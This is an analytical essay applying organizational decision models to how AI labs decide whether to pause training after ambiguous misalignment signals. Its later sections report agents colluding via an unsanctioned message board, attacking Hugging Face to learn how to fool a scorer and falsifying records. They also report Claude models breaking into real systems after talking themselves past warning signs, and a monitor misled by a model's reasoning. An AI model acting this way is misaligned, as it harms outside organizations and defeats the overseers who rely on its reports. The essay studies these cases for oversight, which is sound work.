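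The other centre of power is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors and can remove them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to find directors willing to do it.

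Vacancies can weaken that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty shortly before the filing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, breaking ties. If the tie-break applied to a vote on his own job, the trust's directors would have needed the vote of a shareholder-chosen director to remove him. The trust could have solved this by filling the seat.

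Shareholders also have a check on the trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of them could overrule the trustees, and the required majority was to increase over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under the new design, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

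This protects a leader who wants to pause better than it restrains one who doesn't. If Amodei and most of the founders want to stop training, outside investors can't outvote them, and the company warns those investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. If the trust wants to stop training and the founders don't, it has to work through directors, and the founders may be able to undo what it does. The board's safety and risk committee had two members at the time of the filing, both from outside the AI industry, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

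### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board tried to use its formal power on Friday, 17 November 2023. Four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board governed the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, so it clearly had the right to dismiss Altman, and investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, the largest of them.

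By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

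Sutskever described the preparations for Altman's removal under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered the removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

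This is close to what Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found at Alpha. Senior people who thought they couldn't challenge a dominant leader openly did so in secret. The secrecy may also have caused the directors to lose, because they hadn't prepared the staff or Microsoft and gave the public almost no explanation.

The directors also lacked a replacement the staff would follow. They appointed two interim chief executives within three days. They also explored a merger with Anthropic, which Amodei rejected, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

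So Altman's actual power was much greater than his formal power, but it depended on other people's support. If the employees had been indifferent, as Sutskever expected, the dismissal would probably have stood. Many of them also had money at stake, because the crisis seemed likely to stop a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The same employees might be much less loyal to a chief executive who wanted to stop training, since a pause could lower the value of their shares.

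The crisis is only indirect evidence about pauses, because a law firm's review for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

### What the model predicts

If the chief executive decides whether to pause, labs with the same evidence will respond differently because their chief executives hold different beliefs. A lab's response should also change when its chief executive changes, even if its rules and staff stay the same.

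An analyst can rely on what the leader said or wrote before the decision, to avoid inferring the leader's beliefs from the decision itself. Such statements are imperfect evidence because chief executives also speak to please investors, recruits and governments.

A lab's leader can also reverse a policy quickly, without waiting for anyone to revise a framework. Krasner pointed out that routines explain small adjustments much better than sudden reversals, such as President Nixon's visit to China. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic ruled out slowing down unilaterally in its October prospectus, yet within weeks Amodei had decided to delay the company's next model.

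A leader can decide quickly and still take advice. *Making fast strategic decisions in high-velocity environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) found that the microcomputer firms that decided quickly used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. The fast firms' chief executives typically took advice from the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced colleagues. At a lab, it may matter a great deal whether one of those colleagues works on safety.

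Finally, a leader who made the decision should announce it personally and give personal reasons for it. This is the weakest of the predictions, because announcing important decisions is part of a leader's job. It is a little more informative when someone else explains the decision. OpenAI's head of safety systems did much of the explaining when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is slight evidence against Altman having imposed his own view on everyone else. But he might have preferred someone else to deliver the bad news.

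### What reaches the leader's desk

A leader can choose only among the options somebody presents. When Kennedy's advisers discussed bombing the missile sites in Cuba, the Air Force had a plan for about 500 sorties, intended to accompany an invasion, although there were only about 40 known sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander wouldn't guarantee that a smaller strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts found the following week that the missiles weren't mobile, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

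Krasner doubted that this changed the outcome, because Kennedy had other reasons to avoid an air strike, including its resemblance to Pearl Harbor. But he conceded that a leader with little time may have to accept the options on offer. He found Allison more convincing on how officials carried out decisions. Kennedy ordered the navy to move the blockade line in from 800 miles to 500, but the ships apparently stayed where they were. A chief executive who orders a stop to training could have similar trouble if nobody has a complete list of the runs that use the model.

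Dominant leaders may also make this problem worse. The Irish Times' *Beware of powerful CEOs* describes research that found companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to withhold bad news and to have their share price crash. That research is about hiding problems from investors, but subordinates can also hide them from the chief executive. Employees who have seen a colleague lose influence for raising an inconclusive warning may wait for proof before raising their own.

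### The forty runs and one person's opinion

To predict the decision in the test case with this model, an analyst has to know who runs the lab. On the earlier figures, a leader who counts everyone's losses pauses if their updated estimate is above 6%, which requires a starting estimate above about 1.3%. A leader who counts only the lab's losses pauses only if their starting estimate was above about 3.4%.

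Suppose the three most senior people all count everyone's losses and start with estimates of 0.5%, 1% and 4%. The evidence raises these to about 2.5%, 4.8% and 17%. If they vote, the lab continues by two to one. If they average their starting estimates and then apply the evidence, they get about 8.5% and the lab pauses. If one of them is a dominant chief executive, the lab pauses only if that person is the one at 17%, so the choice of chief executive matters more than the monitors' findings.

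A dominant leader also has less need to compromise, so the full six-week stop, or no stop at all, becomes more likely than it would be if the departments negotiated, and a two-week stop becomes less likely. The chief executive could decide to pause within a day of the first briefing, and the pause could end just as abruptly. If the board replaced a worried chief executive in the third week with someone whose starting estimate was 1%, training would resume, even if nobody had learned anything new about the forty runs.

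## The garbage-can model

Even a dominant chief executive can attend to only a few questions a day. Whether the forty flagged runs are among them may depend on which meetings happen that week, who turns up, and what else those people want to settle. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) built a theory on such coincidences in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They compared an occasion for a decision to a rubbish bin, into which people throw whatever problems and proposals they have at the time. The decision depends on what ends up in the bin, which depends partly on what other bins are available.

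They meant the theory for what they called organized anarchies, which have three features:

- Unclear preferences: people have vague or inconsistent goals, and find out what they want partly by acting.
- Unclear technology: people don't understand how their own organization gets its results, so they rely on trial and error.
- Shifting participation: people drift in and out of decisions, depending on what else needs their time.

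Their main example was the university, though they thought almost every organization is like this in places, some of the time.

Four things flow through such an organization, largely independently of one another. Problems are whatever worries people, from a fault in a product to their own careers. Participants are the people with time to spend on a decision. Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization must decide something, such as whether to sign a contract. Solutions can exist before anyone has the problem they solve. Cohen and colleagues described a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question", meaning that people with a product or a favourite plan look for reasons to use it.

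A decision can come about by resolution, oversight or flight. Suppose a committee has to approve a computing budget, and some researchers have a grievance about how managers share out the chips. If the committee settles the grievance and then approves the budget, it has decided by resolution. If it approves the budget quickly while the researchers are pressing their grievance elsewhere, it has decided by oversight. If it argues about the grievance for weeks, and approves the budget only after the researchers give up and take the grievance to another committee, it has decided by flight. Oversight and flight both leave the grievance unresolved.

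### The simulation

Cohen and colleagues turned part of this theory into a computer program. Each run lasts twenty periods and has ten people, ten choices and twenty problems. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods.

The only resource is effort, called energy. Each problem needs 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units, depending on how heavy the run's load is. The ten people together supply 5.5 units per period. The program multiplies this by 0.6, which represents the quality of the available solutions, so 3.3 units per period are usable, or 66 over the whole run. Under the heaviest load, the twenty problems need exactly 66 units, so the organization can solve them all only if it wastes no usable energy.

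Every period follows the same steps:

1. Each person joins one of the choices open to them. They pick the one that was closest to a decision at the end of the previous period, which means the one with the smallest gap between the energy it needs and the energy people have already spent on it.
2. The program assigns each problem to a choice by the same rule.
3. The program adds up the useful energy that people have spent on each choice so far.
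4. If the total covers the needs of all the problems now at that choice, the organization makes the choice and those problems disappear.

Suppose four people with 0.55 units each are working on a choice that has two problems, each needing 2.2 units. Together they contribute 1.32 useful units per period, so they need four periods to reach 4.4. But if both problems move to another choice after two periods, the first choice has no problems left to solve, and the organization makes it at once.

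An access structure determines which choices a problem can reach. With open access, any problem can reach any choice. With hierarchical access, important problems can reach many choices, and only important problems can reach the most important choices. With specialized access, each problem can reach only one choice. Similar patterns determine who can take part in which choices. Energy can be divided between senior and junior people in three ways. Combining these patterns and divisions with the three loads gives 81 kinds of organization. Cohen and colleagues ran each kind with four orders of arrival, for a total of 324 runs.

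On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. The table shows the percentage of choices that solved at least one problem.

| Load | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% |
| All loads | 26% | 37% | 58% |

Specialized access does best because a problem that can reach only one choice can't move away from it. A lab could imitate this by giving one review sole responsibility for models that hide what they do. But problems then wait longer before anyone takes them up, and decisions usually take longer too. How well this works may also depend on the lab's size. *Analysis of Organizational Decision-Making from Cost-Time Performance Perspectives* (Ando and Tsurusaki, 2025) reports newer simulations in which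 formal structure made small organizations more efficient, but made large ones less efficient if their decision-makers also had wide responsibilities.

Organizations solved fewer problems through important choices than through minor ones. In the runs with a hierarchy, among choices that arrived early, organizations made 86% of the important ones by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the minor ones. Arriving late made a problem less likely to be solved mainly if it was minor. Organizations solved 48% of the minor problems that came early and 25% of those that came late, compared with 46% and 44% for important problems. The forty flagged runs could easily look like a minor problem that has come late.

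### Trouble with the program

In the table, organizations with open access solved far more under a heavy load (35%) than under a moderate one (4%), and it is hard to see why extra work would help. A reconstruction in the Computational Model Library, a public collection of simulations, showed that the program is unstable when the load is heavy and nothing restricts where people and problems can go.

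The simulation has more basic faults. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its people and problems move together. Everyone uses the same rule, so they tend to go to the same choice, and all the problems go with them. In a lab, this would mean the entire staff going from one meeting to the next and taking all the lab's problems along. The theory is about people and problems that move independently and meet by chance, so Bendor and colleagues concluded that the theory and the simulation were incompatible. They also thought the verbal theory was a poor foundation for further research.

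*Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator* (Inamizu, 2006) also found that people moved together when nothing restricted them. The timing of arrivals affected decisions in hierarchical organizations, where earlier writers had not expected it to. Inamizu later converted the original FORTRAN code to run in Excel and found that it failed to detect the three kinds of decision properly. The code sometimes recorded a decision when nobody was taking part. It also treated new choices as if they already had problems, perhaps to prevent decisions without participants. The percentages in the table are therefore less reliable than they appear.

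In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2001) replied that Bendor and colleagues' plan for rescuing the theory was alien to its spirit and closer to "unproductive tribal warfare" than to dialogue. According to *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2008), he explained the lockstep by saying that the program moves people and problems together because members of an organization often meet the same problems repeatedly. But Cohen and colleagues had presented these repeated meetings as a finding, and Fioretti and Lomi point out that they aren't much of a finding if the program forces them to happen.

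*Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science* (Healy, 2010) offers the defence that the model's lasting contribution was its imagery, and that critics attacked the simulation because they had no effective argument against the imagery. That may be true, but anyone who makes this defence can't also cite the simulation's results as support.

Fioretti and Lomi tried to repair the simulation instead. In their version, people, problems, solutions and choice opportunities move randomly around a grid and interact when they land on the same square. Five of the original eight conclusions still held. Most decisions still solved no problems, important choices still solved fewer problems than minor ones, and in about 63% of people's encounters with problems, they had met the problem before. The conclusion that organizations deal with important problems first no longer held.

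This shows that the theory can produce its main results without the lockstep, but it is weak evidence about real organizations. Fioretti and Lomi explain that decisions by oversight are common because three things are more likely to meet by chance than four. In a lab, what comes together is not left only to chance, because somebody writes an agenda.

### Evidence from people

Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, had 64 volunteers play a smaller version of the simulation in groups of four. Each group played ten games, each with eight choices and sixteen problems over ten periods. The players could work on any choice, but the computer moved the problems. Solving more problems gave a group's members a better chance of winning a cash prize.

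The groups made 62% of their choices by flight or oversight, compared with 60% in a simulation with the same settings. They solved about three of the sixteen problems and did not improve over the ten rounds. Simulated players who chose at random solved about six. In interviews, players said they had confused one another. The program's rule was to join the choice closest to a decision, but players did this only 57% of the time, and 34% of the time they joined the choice furthest from a decision.

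These players all had the same clear goal, so difficulty in coordinating may be enough to make an organization behave like a garbage can, even if its members know and agree on what they want. But the experiment's design made the problems move, and field research is needed to show whether problems in real organizations drift from meeting to meeting like this.

In *Simulation and organizational studies in Japan*, Takahashi (2020) argues that lessons from a simulation are "no more than a delusion" unless survey data support them. He had looked for such data by asking Japanese employees about *yarisugoshi*, roughly "letting something pass until it goes away". In *On the "yarisugoshi" phenomenon* (Takahashi, 2023), he reports that about half of people have experienced it and that it tends to occur when burdens increase. He considers it partly useful because it protects overloaded staff and limits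 the damage incompetent bosses do. His findings support the idea of flight, though letting an order pass isn't quite the same as moving a problem to another committee.

Glynn, Greve and Rao's *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* describes a study of open-source software, which found that hard bugs attracted fewer programmers, and that the more programmers were working on a bug, the more others joined them. If labs are similar, most engineers will work on the faulty-environment explanation of the forty runs, where they can make visible progress, and few will investigate whether the model has a concealed aim.

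### Is a frontier lab an organized anarchy?

Unclear technology is the condition that labs most obviously meet. Their engineers know how to make a model more capable and can measure progress daily, but nobody can reliably explain why a model left a breach out of a summary. Labs usually respond by changing the training and checking whether the behaviour stops, which is close to the trial and error that Cohen and colleagues described.

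Preferences are a harder case. A lab's safety promises can conflict with its revenue targets, and people are left to work out what they meant by a phrase such as the "significant lead" in Anthropic's pause policy when they have to decide. Anthropic delayed its next model soon after a prospectus seemed to rule this out. This looks like an organization finding out what it wants by acting, but it could equally be a chief executive changing his mind. People at a lab also have little doubt that they want the next model to be good and on time.

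Who takes part in a decision depends on the kind of evidence. Chance plays little part under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because each serious security alarm goes to particular teams. A vague worry has no assigned group. Whoever raised it may change jobs, as both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did in 2024, and an executive busy with a launch may attend one discussion of it and miss the next.

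A lab as a whole is therefore probably not an organized anarchy, and it is least like one in an emergency. The description fits best in the weeks between the first odd result and a formal review, when nobody can say who is responsible for dealing with it. A strong hierarchy doesn't necessarily prevent chance from influencing decisions, if Inamizu is right that timing affects hierarchical organizations most.

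Overload would make things worse. Glynn and colleagues treat problems as a queue. In the simplest case, an investigator who can settle ten cases a week and receives five finishes each one, on average, about a fifth of a week after it arrives. If nine arrive each week, the average rises to a week. Staff can shorten the queue by dropping cases that have waited too long, but then they solve fewer cases. A lab that rewards investigators for closing cases quickly gives them a reason to drop the slow ones, and finding the cause of the forty runs might take more than six weeks.

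### The forty runs in the wrong meeting

Suppose someone notices the pattern. The next meeting about the model is the weekly training review, where attendees have to decide whether to add some coding tasks to the reinforcement learning. A researcher brings up the forty runs, nobody can explain them, and the attendees postpone the decision.

On Thursday the executives meet to settle the security budget. The security team has wanted tighter controls on the model's tools since the spring and has twice failed to get the money. Now it can point to forty runs in which the model went outside its permitted scope. The executives approve the upgrade, and the forty runs become an item in the security team's project. At the next training review nobody has an open question, so the reviewers approve the new tasks. This is called a decision by flight because the problem moved to another project before the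 reviewers decided.

Seven weeks later, the launch review approves the launch without discussing the forty runs, because they are on the security team's list. This is a decision by oversight. No one has concluded that a concealed aim is unlikely, although everyone in the room may think somebody else has.

The upgrade should reduce the number of breaches, but it doesn't stop a model from leaving breaches out of its summaries.

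A lab could also pause by the same kind of accident. If engineers already wanted to stop the runs for two weeks to rebuild the underlying systems, the forty runs would give them a reason to do it now. OpenAI's pause of August 2026 may be an example, if its engineers had already wanted the security upgrades. Such a pause would end when the engineers finished rebuilding, whether or not anyone had found the cause of the forty runs.

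The outcome depends on timing and hardly at all on the estimated chance of misalignment. If the pattern had been discovered a week later, after the budget meeting, the security team's proposal would probably have failed again, and the training review would have had to deal with the question or leave it for another meeting.

### What would count against this reading

Stories like this one are easy to write afterwards, because an analyst who knows the outcome can nearly always find a meeting where the subject came up and an old proposal that resembles the remedy. Knudsen and colleagues call the model "a veritable Rorschach test for social scientists", in which supporters and critics both see what they were looking for.

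To test the garbage-can model fairly, somebody inside the lab would list, on the day the flags appear, the meetings due in the next few weeks, who is likely to attend them, and which proposals are waiting for money. If the model is right, the remedy will come from that list and the question will go to whichever meeting has room for it. The model would be wrong if the same few people followed the forty runs from the first flag to the launch review, and the lab held the launch until they had an answer. A remedy that nobody had thought of before would also count against the model, particularly if it was designed to tell a concealed aim from a faulty environment.

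The fact that the remedy already existed is weaker evidence for the garbage-can model than it seems, because a sensible lab would also use an existing tool that suited the problem. A better test is whether the executives would have approved the same upgrade if the forty runs had shown something else, such as a model that stayed within its scope but lied about its results. If they would have, the upgrade's supporters were looking for an excuse to adopt it.

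The best test of the model would be to compare similar cases. If the model is right, a lab should respond differently to much the same warning in a quiet month and in the month before a launch, even if it would lose as much by stopping in either. If it responds the same way, timing matters less than the model implies. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012) presents new versions of the model in which behaviour can be chaotic in the short run but follows a pattern over many decisions. The pattern depends on how far people's preferences conflict, what they pay attention to and how often they make mistakes. If an analyst could predict a lab's decisions just from what its senior people want and how much power each has, the bargaining model would explain those decisions better than the garbage-can model.

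## How a lab decides what an ambiguous signal means

Before a lab can choose what to do about forty flagged runs, somebody has to describe them. Calling them "concealed breaches" makes them sound like a reason to stop, rather than the bug that "incomplete summaries" would suggest. The psychologist Karl Weick used the term sensemaking for this step, in which people settle what a puzzling event is. If he was right about its importance, the description often affects the decision more than the later comparison of options does.

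In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), Weick argued that people pick out a few cues, fit them to something familiar, and stop looking once they have a story plausible enough to act on. They do this together, so one person's calm reassures the others. His best-known example is a forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, which killed thirteen firefighters in 1949. The crew expected a "10 o'clock fire", meaning one they could control by ten the next morning. One man stopped to take photographs, which made the fire look less serious to the others. By the time they realized how dangerous it was, most of them couldn't outrun it.

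### Missing facts and rival readings

*Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Richard Daft and Robert Lengel, 1986) distinguishes uncertainty from equivocality. People who are uncertain lack facts that they can get by asking questions. When a situation is equivocal, people interpret the same facts in conflicting ways, so they may not agree on which question to ask, and more data may not help. Daft and Lengel thought managers resolve equivocality mainly by talking, preferably face to face, until they share a definition of the problem.

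Twenty Questions normally involves only uncertainty, because the players have already chosen a word. The physicist John Wheeler described a round in which the other players had secretly agreed not to choose one. Each could answer as they liked, as long as the answers stayed consistent, so the final word depended on the guesser's questions.

A lab can lack facts and also disagree about what the facts mean. An engineer can check whether the forty runs cluster in a few training environments. Suppose they do, and those environments rewarded short summaries. One manager concludes that the lab has found a bug, and another that it has trained a model to hide its breaches. They agree about what happened, so six more weeks of logs might not settle their disagreement. A pause that only gathers facts is less useful to a lab in this position.

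### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known since 1981 that gas sometimes damaged the rings, although the design didn't allow for any damage.

One explanation for the decision to launch Challenger is that managers knew the danger and gambled. The presidential commission on the accident found that managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, overruled their own engineers the night before the launch to accommodate NASA, their main customer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reliance on earlier successes to Russian roulette.

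The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find something similar, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that people had mostly followed the rules. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers acknowledged a problem, ran tests, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. Damage on the next flight then seemed normal if it was no worse than before. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She also noted that an accident would harm NASA far more than a delay, so a manager weighing the consequences had good reason not to risk one.

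Her account is convincing about the years before the accident, when the engineers who later objected had themselves accepted the damage, but less convincing about the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, so the risk was no longer routine. In a private discussion, one of their managers told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation.

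Vaughan's reply is that NASA expected numbers, and the engineers' numbers looked weak. The coldest flight had leaked the most gas, but a flight at 75°F had leaked too. The commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those with no damage. All four at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The figures were already in the records, but nobody had combined them, because the discussion was about the flights with damage.

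### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and those crews had all come home. Managers therefore treated the strike as a maintenance matter to fix before the next flight. Engineers assessing the damage wanted images of the wing taken in orbit. The accident board counted three requests for images, all unsuccessful. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked who had a formal requirement for the images, found nobody who claimed one, and did not pursue the request. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

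The board noted that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe. The classification was also hard to overturn, because managers who thought the damage was minor didn't seek images, and without images the engineers couldn't show otherwise.

But an innocent misreading doesn't easily explain an email Ham sent during the flight. She had looked up NASA's reasons for flying again after a foam strike the previous October, and she called them "lousy." Treating the foam as serious would also have delayed the next launches. People may come to sincerely believe an interpretation partly because it lets them keep their schedule. An outsider would have trouble telling such a belief from a gamble, and so might the people involved.

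### Why luck looks like safety

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project who had skipped an important review. In one version the mission went well, in another the craft developed a serious fault but survived because it happened to be facing the right way, and in a third the craft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

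Another experiment, which they describe with Peter Madsen in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), put people in charge of a Mars rover. A severe sandstorm was almost certain, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Among those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, about 75% drove on. Among those who knew nothing of its history, 13% did. Both groups put the risk at 40%, so the near misses hadn't changed the estimate. They had changed how comfortable people felt with it. (Nobody stood to lose a real rover, which probably made everyone bolder.)

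A clean record is sometimes evidence of safety. In the test case, the lab's estimate of serious misalignment was 10 in 108, or 9.3%. Suppose the lab has released three earlier models with similar flags and seen no harm, and that either all four models share the same fault or none has it. If a misaligned model would cause visible harm in 20% of launches, the chance of three launches without visible harm is 0.8³, or about 51%. The 10 becomes 5.1 and the 108 becomes 103.1, so the estimate falls to about 5%, below the 6% threshold for a lab that counts everyone's losses. If a misaligned model would cause visible harm in only 2% of launches, the estimate falls only to 8.8%. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence against faults that show up quickly than against an aim that a model conceals.

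### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

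They had found a general way to cheat within hours, so they did not need the answers to the test. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify them if it noticed the cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. This looks like concealment to a human overseer, but Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The forty runs are ambiguous in the same way. A model that leaves a breach out of its summary may be trying to get a high score from an automated grader, but the omission misleads the engineer who reads the summary whatever the motive.

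The investigation did not cover agents' use of such message boards in training since May, or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Decoder lists questions that METR thinks a full inquiry should answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Answers would reduce the uncertainty, but they wouldn't settle whether an agent that attacks a company to get a better score has a misaligned aim or is only pursuing its task badly.

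OpenAI had an earlier chance to ask what the agents' unauthorized communication meant. One of its teams saw the communication in late May, but nobody escalated its significance, as Casar (2026), a member of Congress from Texas, points out in a letter that draws on OpenAI's own report. This resembles the foam strikes NASA saw before it lost the shuttle Columbia. Hindsight makes the resemblance look stronger, though, because agents communicating in a test might have led to nothing.

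### Anthropic's four accounts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The tests were simulations, and Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake had left them with access.

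The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that a company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped once it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software around a model in a test) than to an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured by the newest model's behaviour.

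Twenty-one members of Congress joined Rep. Greg Casar in asking Anthropic for more information, including the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that it mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results.

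A week later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: recklessness and motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in the way that lets it continue. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

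Experiments did much to change the company's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with clearer signs that the internet was real. Its output mentioned more often that it might do harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs one at a time, without the history, were much more likely to recognize a real system. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most repeats.

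The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic later walked the letter back and that Dario Amodei agreed the matter could have been handled better. But the letter and the September assessment contradict each other less than they seem to. The letter denied misaligned *goals*, and in September Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task. By then it also counted reckless pursuit of that task as misalignment, so its definition had changed along with its evidence.

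The first reading was also the most convenient for Anthropic, since a company can fix a misconfiguration quickly. Convenience can't explain everything, because Anthropic then published a less flattering account. By then, however, Congress was asking questions and METR was preparing its own review.

### Three readings of the breaches

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What a lab would fix |
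|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and they did | Mythos 5 continued when the signs of a real target became clearer, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed environment | The test environment |
| Reward-seeking | OpenAI's agents mostly wanted to fool the scorer | Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others | The training rewards |
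| Aims of the model's own | The agents organized themselves and altered records | METR and Redwood rarely saw agents trying to deceive people, and Anthropic found no wider goals | Possibly nothing short of retraining or withdrawing the model |

Misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models reached real systems, but not why two of them carried on. Reward-seeking could explain both. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The company's ordinary models did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that faulty rewards can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in July. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which hadn't become more common during training.

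The evidence for independent aims is weakest, but much of the evidence against them comes from the models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete and can mislead an overseer. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

Earlier incidents also affect how serious the next one looks. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, some on American government websites. In one, a small Claude model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. The company considered these cases less severe than some earlier ones and said they had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). That is probably true, but a company that hadn't just investigated four break-ins might have considered a false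 police tip more serious.

### Would catching an escape be enough?

In his 2024 post *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that even dramatic evidence might not settle the question. He imagined a lab that depends on AI for most of its research and catches a copy of its AI trying to escape. Those who want to continue could reply that models often do strange things, that one attempt proves little, and that competitors won't stop.

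Redwood Research had earlier been more hopeful. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* called it plausible that developers would adopt a policy of no longer using any model they caught trying to escape. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers the gloomier case, in which a developer knowingly deploys a scheming model, one that secretly works against its developer. Even then, the developer might put far more of its resources into reducing the danger.

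The events of 2026 fit neither expectation neatly. Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused testing while it improved its sandboxes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, and Casar notes that OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the breach. Anthropic also paused some tests and training. So the strongest version of Shlegeris's worry, that a lab would carry on, was wrong in these cases.

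These cases were easier than Shlegeris's, though, because the agents had harmed outsiders who could complain, and neither lab yet depended on AI for nearly all its research. The message boards that OpenAI's staff saw in May are closer to his case, since only insiders knew about them and the company could treat them as one more oddity. Nobody escalated them. His argument therefore looks stronger for warnings that stay inside a lab than for those that become public incidents.

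### What the forty runs are called

Suppose the lab's previous model left its breaches out of its summaries in one run in 8,000 (an invented number) and launched without trouble. If the first message about the new model says that "incomplete summaries" have risen to one in 5,000, engineers see a slightly worse version of a familiar fault, and the meeting is about how to bring the rate down. If the message instead describes the same cases as forty "concealed breaches", somebody will probably mention Hugging Face, and the meeting is about whether anyone is willing to approve more training. With the same evidence, the lab continues with limits after the first message and may well stop for six weeks after the second.

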